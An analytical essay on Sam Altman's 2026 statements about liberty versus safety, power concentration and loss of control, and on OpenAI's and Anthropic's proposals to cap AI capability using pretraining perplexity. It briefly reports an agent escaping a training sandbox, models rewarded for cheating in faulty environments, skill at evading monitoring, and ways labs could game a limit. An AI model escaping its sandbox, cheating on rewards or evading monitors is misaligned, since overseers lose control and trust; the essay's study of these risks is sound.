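*Our principles* is hard to reconcile with the July claim that trading liberty for safety has always been a loss. In it, Altman wrote that he could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". He used "resilience" to mean society's ability to withstand the dangers AI creates. His example was a model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen. He wanted defences that work against any pathogen, and OpenAI could block some uses of the model until those defences were ready.

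Empowerment is narrower than liberty, since a customer who cannot get help with virology from ChatGPT still has freedom of speech and can still vote. But in the July interview Altman treated wide access to AI as the alternative to authoritarianism, so he can hardly deny that restricting access bears on liberty. He also expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other laboratories to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

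Altman gave one example of excessive caution. In 2019 OpenAI hesitated to publish the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and he now called that "a misplaced worry". OpenAI learned from the episode to release models in stages and watch what happened. The example shows that a company can overestimate a danger, but GPT-2 could barely write a coherent page, so it is poor evidence about models that can break into well-defended computer systems.

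In June Altman and Pachocki compared AI with electricity, which reached American homes unevenly but eventually changed ordinary life for most people. They wanted everyone on Earth to have a "personal AGI". The comparison supports wide access, but households do not own the power station, and in most countries a regulator limits what the electricity company may charge and when it may cut them off. Altman and Pachocki wrote that "public oversight" mattered but did not propose similar rights for ChatGPT users.

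They also compared AI with the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies added seat belts, traffic laws, crash tests and driving licences. They wrote that the aim was never to stop people from driving. All four measures restrict drivers or manufacturers for the sake of safety, and most people would say the restrictions have been worthwhile. Altman had therefore already published several counterexamples to the claim he made in July.

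The same plan included an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki thought that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028 and that such systems would soon determine how fast the technology advanced. They wanted an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development if safety work fell behind.

In April, Altman promised that OpenAI would err "on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty". In June, he shifted the emphasis with a call to "err toward human liberty". A person could hold both views, since the April promise concerned how OpenAI builds and releases its products, but they would lead to opposite decisions about a model whose dangers nobody had yet measured. The June phrase is milder than what he said in July, because erring toward liberty means preferring it in doubtful cases, which leaves room for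 clear cases in which safety should take priority.

### The people who want to protect the world

On 23 August, Altman told the podcaster David Senra how a well-meaning group might become authoritarian. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, reported that Altman feared AI could one day escape human control, but thought this fear might itself lead to control by a few. Altman said some people were so preoccupied with the risks that they "feel a need to protect the world", and would then conclude that everyone should give up a lot of liberty for safety.

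This supports the reading of the July warning in which the few act out of caution rather than ambition. Such people may be harder to oppose than ordinary monopolists because they think giving up control would be irresponsible.

Wheatley called the remarks "almost certainly a thinly veiled reference" to Amodei, who wanted more government regulation and had written in June that Mythos posed "very real risks" to cybersecurity. The guess is reasonable, given how often Altman had criticised Anthropic. But Wheatley also presented Altman as opposing regulation because it would sacrifice liberty. Altman had told reporters in July that he was open to mandatory testing, and in September he welcomed a federal framework for AI safety, as Revell (2026) reported in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*. His objection to a company appointing itself guardian does not apply in the same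 way to rules made by an elected legislature.

Altman also told Senra that AI was about to produce the greatest small-business boom anyone had seen, but he conceded that it was coming more slowly than he had expected because society and the economy needed time to adapt. This delay is a problem for his remedy, because if AI's abilities grow quickly while ordinary people take years to benefit, a small group could use its lead before wide access has done much to spread power.

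### Two dangers in September

On 14 September Altman wrote on X that there were "two ways AI progress could go very badly", both quoted in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026). The first was that humans might lose control of AI, so he said safety techniques had to "stay ahead of progress in model capabilities". The second was that one person, company or country might gain enormous power and use AI to "impress their worldview onto everyone else". He wanted a "narrow middle path" on which neither AI nor a small group of humans gained too much control.

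The path is narrow because a measure against one danger can increase the other. If one careful laboratory had all the powerful models, there would be fewer places where a model could escape, but that laboratory would have extraordinary power. No laboratory would dominate if thousands of organisations trained such models, but any of them might make a fatal mistake. The abundance Altman recommended in July addressed the concentration of power but not the risk of such a mistake.

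Altman had feared that people would lose control of AI since at least 2015. But in the August interview he discussed that danger largely as something that might scare people into accepting control by a few. Three weeks later he treated it as a danger equal to control by a few, with its own remedy.

Altman gave a reason for the change the next day at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference. As Constantin (2026) reported in *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says*, he said that the models had advanced further and faster than people expected. The first ChatGPT model "could barely carry on a conversation", while the latest ones proved Millennium Prize problems, which are famous problems in mathematics. He also called the break-in at Hugging Face the worst accident OpenAI had seen.

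This explanation is plausible. OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem that month, and it later disclosed that it had also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an isolated environment. There was also public pressure. A former Anthropic researcher's resignation post had spread widely the week before, and Amodei had just published an essay asking the industry to slow down. Altman backed the essay the day it appeared and said OpenAI would give outside testers the same access as its staff, according to *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026).

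At Dreamforce, Altman still described the concern that some AI firms could "exert undue influence on the economy, push a worldview out on people", and said, "I think the world is right to be afraid of this." In Constantin's account, "this" meant the companies' power. TRT Haber's Turkish version omitted the companies' power and said the world was right to fear AI.

A company can push a worldview just by changing how its chatbot answers political questions, so Altman was describing a power OpenAI already had to some degree. He also said no company should make its own safety conditional on what rivals did, which was in some tension with his later case for shared rules.

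### Accepting some harm

In an interview with Politico in early October, Altman came closest to saying how much safety he would give up. Stanciuc quoted him as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" to get AI's benefits and preserve people's agency. He would not trade those gains for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse, because he expected people to do far more good than harm with AI. But he would not accept the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control.

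This is a better principle than the one in the July interview. It allows restrictions to prevent catastrophes but rejects them for ordinary crimes that police, banks and software companies can deal with afterwards. The difficult cases lie between the two, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a city's hospitals for a week. That is much worse than a scam, but humanity would still have control of AI.

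The principle also leaves open who would suffer the harm. Waldron asked whose liberty a government reduces when it tries to make the majority safer. The same question applies in reverse here, because a pensioner who loses their life savings to an AI-assisted fraud may not be among those who gain most from the technology. Altman expects the good to outweigh the bad in total, but that would not compensate the pensioner.

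In the same interview, he rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that one laboratory should hold it and share out the gains. He said he understood this view but called it "a completely unacceptable trade-off". He did not say who held this view. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company's proposed rules applied only to frontier models. In July, Amodei had publicly argued that all sufficiently capable models should pass safety tests, which would leave room for several laboratories.

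At the end of October Altman discussed a related subject with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, in a podcast episode titled "Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence" (Parekh, 2026, *OpenAI's 'Trillion AIs' Future*). A single dominant system would combine both of the dangers he warned about in September. Whoever controlled it could control everyone else, and if nobody controlled it, there would be no comparable system to oppose it.

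### Handing decisions to AI

A few people might seize control, or AI might escape human control. In November, the leaders of the AI companies argued about whether people might instead give control away. Early that month, Altman warned against handing decision-making power to advanced AI, in remarks covered by the Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*.

On 25 November, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand such power to superintelligent AI and thought it should in many cases. Axios also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, defended human control without naming Anthropic.

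Amodei gave a different account in Newsweek, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trained Claude not to undermine human oversight, while Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is sound for a single car, but many separate tasks can together amount to governing. AI could end up in charge without anyone voting for it if AI systems already assess taxes, decide benefit claims and draft regulations, and officials approve whatever they produce. Altman and Amodei could then both sincerely support human control while their customers gradually gave it up.

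### The November proposal

Altman and Brockman published their answer five days after the Axios report. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that human empowerment was both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to limit how capable superintelligence became relative to people. They proposed two principles, which Constantin (2026) set out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*:

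- There should be limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and these can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow.
- Developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold.

Altman and Brockman's concern extends beyond the usual worry that AI might have the wrong aims. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their view that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". For example, a perfectly aligned system might recommend a new economic policy for reasons no human can follow. A government could accept or refuse the advice but couldn't judge its merits, and after enough good results it might stop refusing.

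The idea was older than the July interview. In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast frontier AI improved each year, and that an international authority might inspect the most capable projects. But they thought that stopping superintelligence altogether would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

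That earlier argument is a problem for the boldest line of the 2026 proposal, in which Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. OpenAI can keep that promise, but if other companies and governments go ahead, humanity may lose control anyway unless somebody stops them, perhaps through the surveillance Altman had warned about. Altman and Brockman therefore wanted every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment, so that cautious ones would not fall behind.

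Constantin pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to one that did not. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there were no limits. This is fair to the proposal as it stands, since a limit without a number restrains nobody. But Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". If so, the company had already accepted a restriction that no agreement required.

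### Liberty and safety again

Taken literally, the November proposal contradicts the July claim. Developers would give up the freedom to train some models, and customers the chance to use them, for the sake of safety. If trading freedom for safety has always proved a loss in the long term, Altman should expect this trade to be a loss too.

OpenAI would probably answer that the laboratories would agree to the limits, rather than one company imposing them on everyone else. It would probably add that the limits would restrict machines and leave people's other freedoms alone, and that a laboratory could go beyond them if it demonstrated good enough safeguards. It would probably also argue that people who had lost control of their future would have no liberty left, so a limit that prevented this would serve liberty.

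The last of these points is the most convincing, but Altman criticised the same argument in August. The people who "feel a need to protect the world" also believe that a temporary sacrifice will prevent a permanent loss. OpenAI's plan could differ from theirs in who decides, but it only partly settles that question. If four or five companies agree among themselves how capable AI may become, a small group is still deciding for everybody else. Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they gave no procedure for doing so.

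An agreement among competitors also suspends part of the competition that OpenAI said, in the same document, helps "prevent a concentration of power". Competition authorities are usually suspicious when rivals agree to hold back their products. A law that set the limit would avoid this problem and give voters some say, but it would also give the government another way to control access to AI.

In some ways, though, the limits could serve the aim of the July warning better than abundance would. A ceiling on capability would stop the leading laboratory first, while those behind it could keep improving until they reached the same limit. This would shrink the lead that might let one company dominate. A freeze on all development, which Barak had warned about, would instead lock in the existing order. A ceiling on training would also cover models that a company keeps for its own use, which cheap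 public access does not affect.

The agreement would not remove every advantage. A company at the ceiling could still run 10,000 copies of its model while most people ran one. A government could also ignore the agreement and train its models in secret, which would bring back the danger Altman warned of in 2024.

Altman's July statement on *Relentless* is an exception. He accepted trading some liberty for safety in February 2025 and in April, June, October and November 2026. He seems to believe that people should keep their liberty in the face of ordinary dangers, but that restrictions to prevent catastrophes are acceptable if no single company gets to define the catastrophe. That view is more moderate than his July remark, which didn't mention accepting any restrictions.

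### How to measure a limit

Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which they called OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki had proposed this on 22 November. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token of a text. If it gives the correct token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Certainty in the right answer gives a loss of zero, and a probability of one half gives about 0.69. The average over a long text is the log-perplexity:

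log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A lower number means better predictions. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" as models entered the range from 0.68 to 0.7. If the number is calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, a model in that range is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki did not know what the new capabilities would be, and he expected existing methods of checking models to become less reliable.

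Pachocki wanted developers to commit to a first limit and not cross it until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone was a successor to reading the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. His proposal is more specific than Altman and Brockman's, although he did not say what the limit should be either.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised OpenAI for publishing data that laboratories rarely share, released Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. He agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, but thought pretraining loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

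The first is that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reported the OpenAI models Kaplan used as examples, with their scores on a combined measure of ability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
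|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost identical to GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was the more capable model. That is a serious defect if the limit is meant to keep AI from getting too far ahead of people.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily cheat by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggested that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear to be safely below the limit. They still thought a limit on perplexity would be good, and harder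 to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, though weaker than other ways to slow development.

Even honest laboratories would have trouble comparing their average loss per token. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same program equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If the first divides the program into 1,200 tokens and the second into 1,500, their average losses are 0.75 and 0.60, so only the second appears to have crossed a limit of 0.7. Laboratories could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, provided they also agreed on a test text.

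Third, Kaplan feared that a safety limit on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thought was more likely to give models unintended aims. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments. A badly designed one can reward a model for cheating, and the model may then cheat elsewhere. 凤凰网 reported Anthropic's evidence that faulty environments had contributed to some recent incidents.

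Some evidence suggests that a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same perplexity. Their scores on a broad index of ability still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. Ivanov was unsure whether this would hold for closed models, especially if their developers moved all their effort to other kinds of training, as Kaplan expected them to.

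Kaplan objected to using perplexity as the measure but did not reject limits. Pachocki had admitted several of the same weaknesses and had proposed using perplexity together with "other measurements". According to 凤凰网, Kaplan wanted to add measurements of the finished model's ability, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI was speeding up AI research. The last two are closer to the fears Altman described in September, because a model that can hide from its overseers is dangerous whatever its perplexity, and a company whose AI rapidly improves itself could gain a decisive lead.

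These measurements would all come from the laboratories' own unreleased models, so a laboratory could report whatever results it wanted unless outsiders repeated the tests. Altman's September promise to give outside testers the same access as staff would help, but it covered only OpenAI, and the November proposal did not specify who would inspect the other laboratories.
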